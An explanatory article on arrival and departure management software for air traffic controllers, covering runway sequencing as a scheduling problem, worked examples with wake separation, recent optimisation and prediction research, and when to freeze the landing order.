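# AI suggestions for air traffic controllers: landing and take-off order, runways and taxiways, and the controller's right to refuse

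## Who controls aircraft near an airport, and where software comes in

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving in an orderly way. In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs it, and its controllers handle up to 45,000 flights a day, according to *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), a report by the GAO, the audit office of Congress. Controllers watch aircraft on radar or through the tower window, decide what each should do next, and tell the pilots, mostly by radio. Near a busy airport much of the job is putting aircraft in order, because many of them need the same runway within a few minutes. Since about 1990 software has computed this order, called the sequence, and shown it to controllers as a suggestion, which has no effect until a person adopts it. Newer programs also suggest which runway an aircraft should use and when it should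 leave its gate.

A controller directs aircraft mainly by issuing clearances, which are permissions to do a specific thing, such as land or cross a runway. Under the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026), a pilot may deviate from a clearance only in an emergency or after obtaining an amended one. The pilot still has final authority over the aircraft and must request a change if a clearance would endanger it. Most clearances are based on separation, the minimum distance or time that controllers must keep between two aircraft. The FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control* requires US controllers to put separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts ahead of all other duties, and largely lets them use their own judgment to rank the rest.

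### From cruise to gate

On a stormy afternoon, flow managers at the FAA's national command center are the first to affect when an airliner lands at a busy US airport, though they may never speak to its crew. They plan hours ahead with the regional control facilities, the towers and the airlines to try to keep traffic within what the airspace and airports can handle. If they expect too many arrivals, they can start a ground delay program, which the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* describes. The program gives each flight an arrival slot, and subtracting the estimated flying time from that slot gives the takeoff time. A flight with a 17:10 slot and two hours of flying would leave at about 15:10, after waiting on the ground instead of in the air. A ground stop is stricter. It holds all aircraft that meet some criterion, such as a shared destination, on the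 ground until the manager who ordered the stop releases them.

Once the aircraft is in cruise, an en route controller handles it. This controller works in one of the FAA's 22 en route centers, often hundreds of miles from the airport, and manages a block of airspace called a sector. The controller makes decisions about altitude, route and speed minutes ahead, roughly the time an aircraft takes to cross the sector. As the aircraft nears its destination, the controller may also slow it so that it crosses a given point at a planned time instead of arriving early and joining a queue.

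The aircraft then passes to an approach controller. Under FAA rules, a controller must resolve any potential conflict with the other traffic they are responsible for before handing over an aircraft, and the receiving controller normally takes charge only once the aircraft has entered the new area. Approach airspace usually reaches about 40 miles from the main airport, according to an older official job description, *Air Traffic Controllers*. Flying that distance takes about ten minutes in a straight line, and longer on the bent paths that arriving aircraft follow. The approach controller uses turns and speed changes to merge streams of aircraft from several directions into one line for each runway. There is still room to swap two aircraft at the edge of the area, but almost none near the end of the approach.

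A tower controller, whom the FAA calls the local controller, handles the aircraft for its last few miles and is in charge of the runway and the air around the airport. This controller looks a minute or two ahead, at the next few aircraft, and gives the clearance to land. If the aircraft in front is slow to leave the runway, the controller can order a go-around, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs, and controllers must then fit the aircraft into the sequence again. After a normal landing, a ground controller directs the aircraft along the taxiways toward its gate. One person may do more than one of these jobs. AVweb's *Who's Who In The Tower*, written by a working controller, says a tower can have from one to ten positions, depending on the traffic.

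### From gate to climb

A departing crew deals with most of the same people in reverse order. Before the aircraft moves, a controller gives the crew a clearance for their route. Many aircraft park nose-in and need a tug to push them back. SKYbrary's *The Tower Controller* explains that either the tower or the airport's apron management approves the push, depending on local procedure. The ground controller then sends the aircraft to the runway, which largely settles the take-off order, since aircraft in a line on a taxiway can seldom overtake.

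The tower controller clears each aircraft to take off and, where arrivals use the same runway, must find a gap between two landings for it. A departure controller, who works in the same kind of facility as the approach controller, guides the climbing aircraft through the traffic around the airport and hands it over to an en route controller. The flow manager's decision still applies throughout. An aircraft with a slot in a ground delay program should leave as close as possible to its assigned time, so the ground controller may have a queue in which some aircraft can leave at any moment while others have to wait for their assigned times.

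### Why the runway is the bottleneck

In cruise, controllers can put aircraft at different altitudes and on routes side by side. At the runway these paths merge into one line at one height, and normally only one aircraft may use the runway at a time. The landing rate therefore depends on the gap between aircraft. If each flies its final approach at 140 knots (nautical miles per hour) and controllers keep them 3 nautical miles apart, one lands every 77 seconds, or about 46 an hour. If the gap is 5 nautical miles, one lands every 129 seconds, or 28 an hour.

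Some pairs of aircraft need a longer gap, called wake separation, to protect the following aircraft from the turbulent air left by the one ahead. The FAA sorts aircraft into nine wake categories, from A, which holds only the Airbus A380, to the two lightest, H and I, for aircraft under 41,000 pounds. Controllers must keep the minimum wake separation until touchdown, unless the pilot is landing by sight or keeping clear of the other aircraft by sight. A light aircraft landing behind a heavy one takes more runway time than a heavy one landing behind a light one, so the landing order affects how many aircraft can land in a given time.

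Runway capacity is the number of aircraft that can land or take off in an hour. For arrivals, the FAA uses an "airport arrival rate", which managers adjust as conditions change and use to calculate the interval between landings. A rate of 40 means one landing every 90 seconds. Delay is how much later an aircraft is scheduled to land than it could have with no other traffic. If 45 aircraft want to land in an hour when the runway can take 40, five are left over and the last of them waits about seven and a half minutes. A second such hour doubles the wait. The queue shrinks only when demand drops below the rate, and an unused landing interval cannot be recovered.

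Those unused intervals were the main reason for building arrival software, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an expert review of automation in the field. Controllers could not predict flight paths and weather well enough to close every gap, so parts of the final approach stayed empty while aircraft waited elsewhere. Another runway would also help, but building one requires land, money and political consent.

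The default rule for sharing out the runway is "first come, first served". US controllers must follow it as circumstances permit, with a list of exceptions. An aircraft in distress goes ahead of everyone, and air ambulances, search and rescue flights and the president's aircraft also get priority. Controllers depart from the rule for more everyday reasons too, including aircraft speed, route, weather and assigned departure times, according to the pilots' magazine *Flying*. The rule remains the default because it is easy to apply. Nobody has to weigh one airline's flight against another's, and aircraft need few extra turns because they already arrive in roughly that order. According to *Arrival Manager*, a guide from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL (Hasevoets and Conroy, 2010), software generally builds its sequence on the same rule, and some programs then adjust the sequence,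 for instance by grouping aircraft of similar wake category.

### Flow advice, sequence suggestions and alerts

Control-room programs differ in what they show on the screen, who sees it and, most of all, how long that person has to think. News reports tend to call all of them "AI air traffic control".

| Time left | What the software produces | Example | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours before landing | Flow advice | A recommendation to hold flights at their departure airports because the destination expects more than it can take | Flow manager |
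| About 45 minutes before landing | Sequence suggestion | A place in the landing order and a target time for one aircraft | Arrival planner, then the en route and approach controllers |
| Seconds before a possible collision | Alert | A warning on a tower display that two aircraft are dangerously close | Tower controller, who warns the pilots |

Flow advice concerns how many aircraft pass through a given airspace in a given hour. The FAA's SMART gives this kind of advice and does not order aircraft at a single runway. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART covered all 22 en route centers by November 2026. A flow manager who doubts a recommendation has time to call the facilities involved and check another forecast.

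Software called an arrival manager predicts landing times and proposes a landing order, and a departure manager does the same for take-offs. If a controller rejects a suggestion, a flight may be delayed by a few minutes, but the controller has to keep aircraft safely separated either way.

Alerts warn of danger but do not suggest a landing or take-off order. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that warnings had appeared on the tower controllers' screens at least 20 seconds earlier, and that the controllers tried to notify both aircraft but could not prevent the crash. Another alert sounds when an aircraft on final approach is lined up with the wrong runway or a closed one. Some warnings go straight to the pilots instead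 of the controller. TCAS, a collision-avoidance system carried on aircraft, gives pilots instructions to climb or descend.

The three categories overlap a little in practice. The Descent Advisor, an American tool of the 1990s, warned en route controllers of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and suggested a change of speed or altitude to resolve them. But most products clearly fit one category, and evidence about one category is little help in judging the others. For example, if a flow system reduces delays, that does not show that controllers should trust a suggested landing sequence.

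### What "AI" covers

The label "AI" covers at least three techniques. In rule-based optimisation, engineers specify how each type of aircraft flies, the required separation between aircraft and what counts as a good result, and the program searches for the sequence that scores best. Early artificial intelligence generally relied on written rules and symbols, according to the National Academies' *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Airport Industry* (2026). Machine learning instead finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions.

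Learned prediction applies that second method to a narrow question, such as when an aircraft will reach the runway or how long it will take to taxi. Written rules may still set the order. Aimee, a system that the British air traffic provider NATS has tested at Heathrow, learns from camera images and other data to detect what a controller would look for, such as whether an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway. In learned decision-making, the program also picks the action, typically after training on a very large number of simulated cases, and there may be no written rule that a controller or regulator could read to find out why. A product sold as AI can combine all of these, so a controller can't tell from the label alone what kind of mistake to expect. A rule-based program goes wrong when its rules or inputs do not fit the situation, and a learned one can also go wrong when the day is unlike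 anything in its training data.

### Arrival tools since the 1980s

Controllers were using rule-based optimisation software decades before the current wave of AI. NASA and the FAA began work on software to plan arrivals in the 1980s, and Erzberger and Nedell set out a design in *Design of Automated System for Management of Arrival Traffic* (1989). In Germany, the national aerospace research establishment was turning an experimental program called COMPAS into a working one for the Frankfurt control center, as Völckers described in *Arrival Planning and Sequencing with COMPAS-OP at the Frankfurt ATC-Center* (1990). The National Research Council dates the program's operational use from 1991. COMPAS showed controllers a time line of arrivals with one letter beside each aircraft: X to speed it up by as much as two minutes, O to leave it alone, R to delay it by up to four minutes, and H to hold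 it for longer. The controller decided how to gain or lose the time.

The American work became the Center-TRACON Automation System, a set of three tools field-tested at Dallas-Fort Worth and Denver in the mid-1990s. The Traffic Management Advisor computed a sequence and landing times, starting when aircraft were about 200 miles, or 45 minutes, from the final approach. The Descent Advisor turned that plan into speeds and altitudes for en route controllers, and the Final Approach Spacing Tool gave approach controllers a sequence and a runway for each aircraft. The council reported that live use of the spacing tool improved traffic flow by 13 percent and that controllers grew more confident in the advice after using it on real traffic. NASA researchers kept studying how people used the Traffic Management Advisor, and *Human Factors Report* (Lee, Quinn and colleagues, 2000) covers operational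 evaluations held in 1996 and 1998.

European authorities wrote common requirements for arrival managers in the late 1990s, but each country took its own approach. Hasevoets and Conroy found that by 2010 many such systems were in daily use, although some of the 25 busiest European airports still had none. Controllers at some units paid little attention to the arrival manager running in the background, while those at others relied on it so heavily that an outage could reduce the number of aircraft they accepted.

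Since then, the main change in Europe has been to start managing arrivals earlier in the flight. An extended arrival manager starts to work on aircraft while they are still in cruise, so that they can slow down early and spend less time circling near the airport. The current ATM Master Plan's *ATC15.2 Arrival Management Extended to En-route Airspace* (2022) sets the distance at 180 nautical miles or more. This often means asking controllers in a neighbouring country to delay an aircraft to help an airport that is not theirs. NATS has run an extended system since 2014, according to its supplier, Frequentis Orthogon (2022). The rollout is slow. In September 2025 the SESAR Deployment Manager (2025), the body that coordinates such projects in Europe, was still tracking it airport by airport. In the United States, the FAA plans new automation to track aircraft and optimise traffic, at a cost of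 about $10.2 billion, but the GAO found that as of September 2026 the agency had no estimated start or completion date for that phase.

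## The landing and take-off sequence, and what makes one better than another

To suggest a sequence, an arrival or departure manager has to solve a scheduling problem, or at least find a decent solution. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and most formulate it in roughly the same way.

### The problem in symbols

Let eᵢ be the earliest time at which aircraft i could land if no other traffic were in the way, and let tᵢ be the time at which the software plans for it to land. A valid plan obeys two rules:

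- tᵢ ≥ eᵢ for every aircraft i
- tⱼ ≥ tᵢ + sᵢⱼ whenever aircraft i lands before aircraft j

Here sᵢⱼ is the separation, in seconds, that aircraft j needs behind aircraft i. It depends on which goes first. *Algorithms for Scheduling Runway Operations Under Constrained Position Shifting* (Balakrishnan and Chandran, 2010) uses a table in which a small aircraft must land at least 196 seconds behind a heavy one, while a heavy aircraft can follow a small one after 60 seconds.

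A sequence for real traffic has to meet other rules too. Beasley and colleagues (2000), in *Scheduling Aircraft Landings*, gave each aircraft a latest landing time as well as an earliest one. Balakrishnan and Chandran also let the user require that one aircraft land before another, since aircraft on the same route normally cannot overtake each other.

Many plans satisfy all of this, so the software needs an objective to choose between them. Common choices are:

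- total delay, Σ(tᵢ − eᵢ)
- the last landing time, max tᵢ (if a given group of aircraft finishes sooner, the runway has handled more aircraft per hour)
- a weighted cost, Σwᵢ(tᵢ − eᵢ), where wᵢ is what a second of delay to aircraft i costs in fuel, passenger time or money

Take-offs fit the same form, with eᵢ as the earliest time at which the aircraft could start its take-off run. If all the aircraft are landing, a program only has to check the gap between each aircraft and the one directly ahead, because the gaps to earlier aircraft will then be long enough too. If some are taking off, the program has to check earlier aircraft as well. In Balakrishnan and Chandran's table, a take-off needs 75 seconds behind a landing, and a landing needs 60 seconds behind a take-off, so those two gaps alone would put the landings 135 seconds apart. But a large aircraft landing behind a heavy one needs 157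 seconds, whether or not another aircraft takes off in between. The take-off fits into that gap without adding any delay. Between two large aircraft, which need only 69 seconds, the same take-off would add 66 seconds.

### Four aircraft and one swap

Suppose four aircraft are approaching one runway. The earliest times they can land are 0 seconds for heavy H1, 60 for medium M1, 120 for heavy H2 and 180 for medium M2. A medium must land at least 150 seconds after a heavy, a heavy at least 90 seconds after another heavy, and every other pair must be at least 60 seconds apart. These numbers are invented but close to real ones.

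| Aircraft | Earliest landing | First come, first served | Last two swapped | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0 s | 0 s (no delay) | 0 s (no delay) | None |
| M1 | 60 s | 150 s (90 s delay) | 150 s (90 s delay) | None |
| H2 | 120 s | 210 s (90 s delay) | 270 s (150 s delay) | Lands 60 s later |
| M2 | 180 s | 360 s (180 s delay) | 210 s (30 s delay) | Lands 150 s earlier |
| Total delay | | 360 s | 270 s | 90 s less |

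First-come, first-served order puts a medium directly behind a heavy twice, and each time the runway stands idle for most of 150 seconds. The swap puts the two mediums together, so the long gap occurs only once. None of the 24 possible orders has a lower total delay or an earlier last landing than this one.

The new order saves M2 two and a half minutes and delays H2 by one minute. A controller who keeps the original order spares H2 that delay but gives up a total saving of 90 seconds, at least on paper.

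### Too many orders to try them all

Four aircraft can land in 24 different orders, ten in about 3.6 million, and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to check every order for twenty aircraft. *A novel mixed-integer programming approach for the aircraft landing problem* notes that the problem in its general form is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. A control room also can't wait long for an answer, because the aircraft keep moving.

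**Exact methods** find the best order without checking every one. The usual approach, mixed-integer programming, uses a yes-or-no variable for each pair of aircraft to record which lands first. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs. A solver first allows fractional answers, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the delay. It then fixes the variables one by one and abandons any line of search that can no longer beat the best full sequence so far. If the solver finishes, the result is optimal, but it may not finish in time. The same paper reports almost optimal results in a short time for up to 90 aircraft and four runways, while in other tests a commercial solver was still running after ten minutes with only 30 aircraft. Solving time depends heavily on how researchers formulate the problem and how crowded the traffic is.

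Researchers can also use what they know about aircraft to narrow the search. Balakrishnan and Chandran describe a 1980 method by Psaraftis that treats all aircraft of one type as identical, so it only has to decide which type lands next. The method cannot handle time limits for individual aircraft. In *Pruning Rules for Optimal Runway Sequencing*, De Maere, Atkin and Burke found rules for discarding partial orders that cannot lead to a better result, and tested them on real situations at Heathrow. The paper's entry in Britain's 2021 research assessment credits the work with improvements to departure software in live use at the airport.

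**Limits on position shifts** restrict how far an aircraft may move from its first come, first served place. If the limit is two, the eighth aircraft can land anywhere from sixth to tenth. Dear proposed these limits in 1976 because controllers have limited room to reorder traffic and airlines may not accept large changes. The limits also make the computing much easier. With a limit of one place, twenty aircraft have 10,946 permitted orders instead of 2.4 billion billion.

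Balakrishnan and Chandran's program builds the sequence from the front, without checking every allowed sequence one at a time. Whenever two partial sequences contain the same aircraft and end with the same few, it keeps only the faster one, because only the last few aircraft affect what can follow. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of aircraft. It grows much faster with the limit on how many places an aircraft can move, but in practice that limit is rarely above three. On an ordinary PC of the time, sequencing 50 aircraft took less than a thousandth of a second with a limit of one place and 0.9 seconds with a limit of three.

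**Repeated re-planning** divides the problem into short periods. For example, the software plans the next ten minutes, commits to the first five, and then plans again with fresh data. This keeps each calculation small and lets the plan adjust as conditions change. *A New Simheuristic Approach for Stochastic Runway Scheduling* (2022) uses a fixed plan as one of its benchmarks. That plan is calculated as if every arrival time and weather change will match its expected value, and the order never changes afterwards. Real arrival managers also re-plan, but an aircraft keeps its place once it passes the freeze horizon.

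### How fast the newest methods are

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report large gains in speed. *Real-time optimal delay minimization algorithms for aircraft on a same runway* (Lin and Yang, 2026) presents a program to minimise total delay on one runway, or on two parallel runways at most 760 metres apart with landings on one and take-offs on the other. The program adds aircraft one at a time in order of scheduled time, trying each in every position, then checks whether rearranging its neighbours would reduce the delay further. To keep that second search short, it concentrates on places where a lighter aircraft directly follows a heavier one, since those gaps waste the most time. An earlier paper from the same group, *Scheduling problems of aircraft on a same runway and dual runways* (2025), applies the idea to completing a group's landings and take-offs as early as possible.

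Lin and Yang's program took under five seconds with 30 to 60 aircraft on one runway, and under ten seconds with 100 aircraft on two. They compared it with CPLEX, a commercial solver, which they stopped after ten minutes. For 60 landings, the solver's best plan had 10 to 17 percent more total delay than their program's. The difference was only 2 to 4 percent when landings and take-offs were mixed on one runway, because a landing and a take-off need just a short gap between them and the solver could find good plans by alternating the two.

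Lin and Yang's tests show that the program is fast enough to run again each time a new aircraft appears, but an airport should not expect it to cut delay by 17 percent. That figure comes from a comparison with an unfinished calculation, and Lin and Yang give no figures for first come, first served. They also generated the traffic at random and made it very dense. In the 60-aircraft tests, the earliest landing times all fell within 20 or 30 minutes, although landing that many on the runway takes at least an hour.

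*A Dantzig-Wolfe Reformulation for Automated Aircraft Arrival Routing and Scheduling* (Hajizadeh, Polishchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that chooses both landing times and routes through the airspace around Stockholm Arlanda. An earlier version decided on each short segment of each route separately, and could take 40.9 hours to plan a busy half-hour. The new version first lists all 3,821 acceptable paths from the edge of the airspace to the runway, then chooses among whole paths. This is an example of decomposition, in which a program solves the parts of a problem separately and then combines them. The new version took between 5 seconds and 12.65 minutes to plan each half-hour tested from one morning in 2018, and 22 to 59 minutes to plan a full hour with 33 aircraft.

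Those solving times apply when the program treats each half-hour separately, but some aircraft from one half-hour are still in the air when the next begins. When the researchers included these aircraft, the busiest half-hour had a solution only if aircraft could enter the airspace up to nine minutes off their planned times. The average change was about six minutes. The program took about 31 minutes to find this solution, slightly longer than the period it covered. The test was deliberately hard, because the researchers had relabelled some medium and heavy aircraft as light ones, but it shows that solving can take much longer when a model includes more of the real situation.

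*A Data-Driven Model Predictive Control Framework for Multi-Aircraft TMA Routing* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses model predictive control to choose routes, speeds and holding times within 50 nautical miles of Singapore Changi. The program plans ahead, carries out only the first part of its plan, observes the result and plans again. For a recorded hour with 36 arrivals, planning ten minutes ahead and carrying out the first five cut the computing time from 785 seconds for a one-time calculation to 103, with the same average landing time. With 28 arrivals it saved no computing time, and with 25 the result was very slightly worse. The method therefore helps mainly in the busiest hours, when a one-time calculation takes too long.

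None of these three projects involved controllers. Lin and Yang simulated the traffic, Hajizadeh and colleagues used recorded arrivals, and Zhang and colleagues fed recorded arrivals into a simulator. Their solving times cover only the computer's work and leave out the time a controller needs to read a new sequence, judge it and instruct the pilots. A program may be able to produce a new plan every ten seconds, but controllers could not use plans that changed that often.

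### What "better" means

In the four-aircraft example, the swap improves both total delay and the last landing time, but a different order can improve one and worsen the other. If the controller lands both mediums first, in the order M1, M2, H1, H2, the landings take place at 60, 180, 240 and 330 seconds. The last aircraft lands 30 seconds sooner than under first come, first served, but total delay rises from 360 to 450 seconds because H1 waits four minutes for aircraft that were behind it.

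In *A Study of Tradeoffs in Scheduling Terminal-Area Operations*, Lee and Balakrishnan found that maximising throughput could increase average delay, and that minimising delay was the better aim in most cases. In Balakrishnan and Chandran's simulations, however, orders chosen to finish early usually reduced average delay too. The position limits may help here, because a limit of less than two places rules out orders like the one above, in which H1 drops two places.

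Simulations give a reasonable idea of how much reordering can gain over first come, first served. Balakrishnan and Chandran generated random traffic based on routes into Denver. At 40 aircraft an hour, the best order finished about 5 percent sooner, which saves three minutes in an hour or makes room for two or three more landings. The gain was smaller when fewer aircraft arrived, because reordering could not fill the idle time between them. It also depended on the mix of aircraft. If every aircraft belonged to the same wake category, the required gaps would all be equal and swapping two aircraft would gain nothing.

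**Fuel and passengers** can make the swap worse than first come, first served. Say H2 carries 300 people and M2 carries 100. The swap saves M2's passengers 150 seconds each, or 15,000 passenger-seconds, but delays H2's by 60 seconds each, or 18,000. It also increases total fuel use if the heavy burns more than 2.5 times as much per minute as the medium. A weighted objective can take account of passengers and fuel, but somebody has to choose the weights, and airlines have good reason to disagree about them. Hajizadeh and colleagues leave delay out of their objective, so their "optimal" sequence is not optimal in the same sense as Lin and Yang's. They minimise the distance flown and the area that the routes cover, and they plan for every aircraft to descend with its engines near idle, to save fuel and reduce noise.

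**Fairness** is harder to put into a formula. *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025) treats first come, first served as the fair order. For each aircraft, it squares the difference between the actual and target times, then multiplies the result by the number of places the aircraft has moved. If the target is the earliest landing time, first come, first served gets a perfect score of zero in the four-aircraft example, even though M2 waits three minutes. The swap scores 23,400, although its longest wait is only two and a half minutes. An airline that cares about the longest wait would prefer the swap. The paper also finds that using the runway as fully as possible requires more movement away from first come, first served, so some conflict with this kind of fairness is unavoidable.

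Position limits are the usual compromise. *Integrated Scheduling Model for Arrivals and Departures in Metroplex Terminal Area* (2025) allows each arrival to move by the equivalent of two places, mainly to spare controllers extra work. Such a limit protects individual flights but doesn't stop small delays from adding up for one airline over time. Lin and Yang show that when every aircraft is already late, landing the lightest first and the heaviest last is often the best order. An airline that flies mostly heavy aircraft could therefore lose a minute or two repeatedly, even if every flight stayed within the limit. To detect this, an airport would have to add up each airline's gains and losses over weeks or months.

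**Robustness** is how well a sequence holds up when aircraft do not arrive exactly as predicted. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Robust Runway Scheduling*, by Chandran and Balakrishnan, defines it as the probability that every gap is long enough that no controller has to step in. Longer gaps raise this probability but reduce throughput. Their program calculates the whole trade-off between robustness and throughput, so whoever runs the airport can choose a balance.

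Robustness can also conflict with fairness. In one of their examples, 20 aircraft land on one runway, and the program may move each by up to two places. The program's sequence finishes at practically the same time as a first-come, first-served sequence with standard safety margins, and it is much less likely to need a controller's help. But one small aircraft drops from fifteenth to seventeenth and lands almost six minutes later than it would have, while a heavy aircraft moves up two places and lands three minutes earlier.

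### When the predictions are wrong

Every calculation so far treats the earliest times eᵢ as known. In practice they are forecasts, and wind, pilots and other controllers' instructions all affect them. In the four-aircraft example, M2 might be late and unable to land before 255 seconds instead of 180. If the controller keeps the swapped order, H2 has to wait behind it and lands at 315. The total delay is then the same as under first come, first served, so a 75-second error for one aircraft removes the whole gain from the swap. A larger error would make the swap worse than keeping the original order. First come, first served is less sensitive to this error here, because it schedules M2 to land at 360 seconds, three minutes after its forecast earliest time.

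If the software detects the problem early, it can propose the original order again. But the controller may already have slowed H2 to make room, and that lost time is hard to recover. So a swap predicted to save 90 seconds is more useful if it would still save some time when either aircraft is a minute late.

The usual defence is to add a safety margin, or buffer, to each gap. In their 20-aircraft example, Chandran and Balakrishnan assume that an aircraft with a modern flight management system can miss its planned landing time by up to 150 seconds either way, and one without by up to 300. For the standard schedule, they add 12 seconds to a gap if both aircraft have such a system and 24 seconds otherwise. Adding 24 seconds to each of the three gaps in the four-aircraft example would move the last landing in the swapped order from 270 seconds to 342. That loses 72 of the 90 seconds the swap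 saved, although a cautious controller would add buffers to the original order too. More accurate predictions would allow smaller buffers, which can increase capacity even if the sequence stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of growing errors by running the busiest hour 100 times at each of several levels of random disturbance to flying and holding times, from 5 to 20 percent. As the disturbance grew, the average landing time rose only slightly, but more runs ended without a workable schedule. A simpler method, which finds a route for one aircraft at a time, did far worse and succeeded in only one of 100 runs at the highest level. In a control room, a failed run would leave the controller without a suggestion, probably when the traffic was already hard to manage.

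*Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (Kim, Yoon and Lee, 2025) describes a neural network trained on a year of recorded flights into Incheon, near Seoul. The network predicts when each aircraft will land, and how uncertain that prediction is, from two minutes of radar-like tracking data within 70 nautical miles of the airport. Its average error was 38 seconds, compared with 56 for the best of the older methods, partly because it uses data on all the aircraft together. In one case, a controller gave an Air Canada flight a shortcut because there was room behind the aircraft ahead. The older methods predicted that a Korean Air flight with a shorter route would land first, but the network correctly predicted that the Air Canada flight would.

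Yet the predicted order improved much less than the predicted times. The average error fell by about a third, but the share of aircraft pairs in the wrong order only went from about 1.1 percent to 0.9. Most pairs are so far apart that any decent method gets them right. The close pairs are the ones that matter for sequencing, and they remain difficult. If two aircraft should land 60 seconds apart and each prediction has a typical error of 58 seconds, about what Kim and colleagues measured when they gave large errors extra weight, the order will be wrong roughly 23 percent of the time. (This assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.)

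Stating the uncertainty of each predicted landing time helps in such cases. Two aircraft may have predicted times 30 seconds apart, one almost certain and the other possibly two minutes out. A program given only the two times would fix an order straight away, whereas one also given the uncertainty could wait or leave a larger gap. In Kim and colleagues' examples, the uncertainty was low on a clear day with orderly traffic. It rose sharply when one aircraft left its route in cloudy weather and it became unclear when each aircraft would land. However, their model assumes that errors are symmetrical, which is doubtful because an aircraft can lose ten minutes in a holding pattern but can seldom gain more than one or two.

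A sequencing program needs the earliest time at which an aircraft could land. Kim and colleagues' network instead predicts when it will land, including any delay that controllers are likely to impose, because it was trained on flights that controllers had already sequenced. A program that treated this prediction as the earliest time would carry past delays into the new plan and could miss a chance to land the aircraft sooner. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by predicting when aircraft will reach the edge of the airport's airspace, before most of the holding and turning. Even so, their average error was 170 seconds, more than twice the 75 seconds that cancelled the gain from the swap.

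Kim and colleagues tested their predictions only on recorded traffic, without controllers. They suggest using eye-tracking to check whether the network gives weight to the same aircraft a controller would watch.

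## Suggestions for arriving aircraft

Arrival manager software first predicts when each aircraft will land, then puts the aircraft in order, and then turns that sequence into advice a controller can use, such as "lose two minutes". It repeats these steps as new data come in, until each aircraft passes the freeze horizon and its place in the sequence is fixed.

### From radar track to target time

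Flight 27 is an invented medium-sized airliner heading for a busy single runway. At 14:20 it is in cruise, 40 minutes from landing. The arrival manager receives its position, altitude and speed from surveillance, its type and route from the flight plan, and the wind from a weather forecast. A trajectory predictor, a mathematical model of how that type of aircraft flies, calculates its progress along the route in small steps and gives a landing time of 15:00:00. Errors in such a prediction can come from the algorithm, the aircraft model or the input data, according to Tielrooij (2022), in *Arrival Management Support in the Presence of Prediction Uncertainty*.

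The software compares this time with its predictions for the other arrivals and computes a sequence. It places Flight 27 fifth, directly behind a heavy aircraft with a target time of 14:59:30. If a medium aircraft must land at least 150 seconds after a heavy one, Flight 27 gets a target time of 15:02:00. That is two minutes later than predicted, so Flight 27 has two minutes to lose. Other aircraft may have a little time to gain.

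Controllers see the result on a time line, a vertical scale of minutes with a label for each aircraft beside its landing time. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic organisation, has used a display of this kind since 2018. At many units one person, called the sequence manager in Europe and the traffic management coordinator in the United States, watches the whole line. The sequence manager can usually swap two aircraft by hand or keep a gap open, and the software then recalculates the rest. The en route controller handling Flight 27 mainly needs to know about the two minutes.

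In the United States, controllers call this way of working time-based metering. The FAA's program for it, Time Based Flow Management, succeeded the Traffic Management Advisor and uses the same basic method. Unlike SMART, it gives each individual aircraft a time to cross a metering fix, often a point near the edge of approach airspace. It also shows en route controllers how much they still have to delay the aircraft before it reaches that point. Flight 27, predicted to cross at 14:45, might have a metering time of 14:47.

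### When to freeze the order

The landing order has to stop changing at some point, or controllers would keep working on plans that the next update replaces. Fixing it early gives them time to act. If the software fixes Flight 27's place at 14:20, the en route controller has 25 minutes in which to delay the flight by two, and can do so by slowing it from 450 to 417 knots. If the software waits until 14:50, Flight 27 is already in approach airspace, flying at perhaps 220 knots. The approach controller then has to add more than seven nautical miles to its path, at a low altitude where jets burn more fuel.

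But an early order is more likely to be wrong. Suppose 45 aircraft land in an hour, so that neighbours in the sequence are 80 seconds apart. Tielrooij gives 30 seconds as the typical error (standard deviation) of a prediction made by an aircraft's own flight computer 20 minutes before an arrival point. If both neighbours have errors of that size, there is only about a 3 percent chance that they would naturally arrive in the opposite order. For an aircraft still on the ground at its departure airport, the typical error can be 15 minutes. The chance that such an aircraft and an airborne neighbour are in the wrong order is about 46 percent, little better than tossing a coin. (Both figures assume independent errors that follow a bell curve.)

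When an early landing order turns out to be wrong, controllers can keep it and waste runway time, or change it and reverse some of their instructions. For example, a flight might have to speed up again after 20 minutes of flying slowly. Such revisions can cancel the fuel saving from the early decision or leave the flight worse off than if nobody had acted.

European arrival managers typically make their decisions 30 to 40 minutes before landing. Flights between many of Europe's large airports take only slightly longer than that, so an extended arrival manager, which plans further ahead, has to include flights that are still boarding. A boarding delay caused by one late passenger can then disrupt the landing sequence at an airport in another country.

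Tielrooij tried to make longer horizons workable by drawing the uncertainty of each landing time on the time line. The display showed no advantage in two experiments with a single time line or in a third with several runways. Participants had trouble understanding the uncertainty shown. They had to think about several ways the traffic might develop, rather than one, and how likely each was. With real prediction errors from 2014, the display would have offered little useful information more than 30 minutes before landing, though better predictions should make it useful earlier.

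Tielrooij also proposes calculating a "stable sequence horizon", the time before landing within which aircraft are unlikely to change places. This by-product of the work may be more useful than the display, because an arrival manager could freeze the order earlier on a calm day and later on a disrupted one, instead of using the same horizon every day.

### An order, a time, a speed or a turn

Arrival software can make four kinds of suggestion, which differ in how much they leave to the controller.

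| Suggestion | What it would be for Flight 27 | What the controller still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the order | Land fifth, behind the heavy | How far behind, and how to get it there |
| Target time | Enter approach airspace at 14:47 and land at 15:02 | Whether to use speed, a longer route or a holding pattern |
| Speed | Fly at 417 knots over the ground until 14:47 | Whether the slower speed causes a conflict with other traffic |
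| Turn | Turn left toward the final approach in 20 seconds | Whether the turn is safe and sensible |

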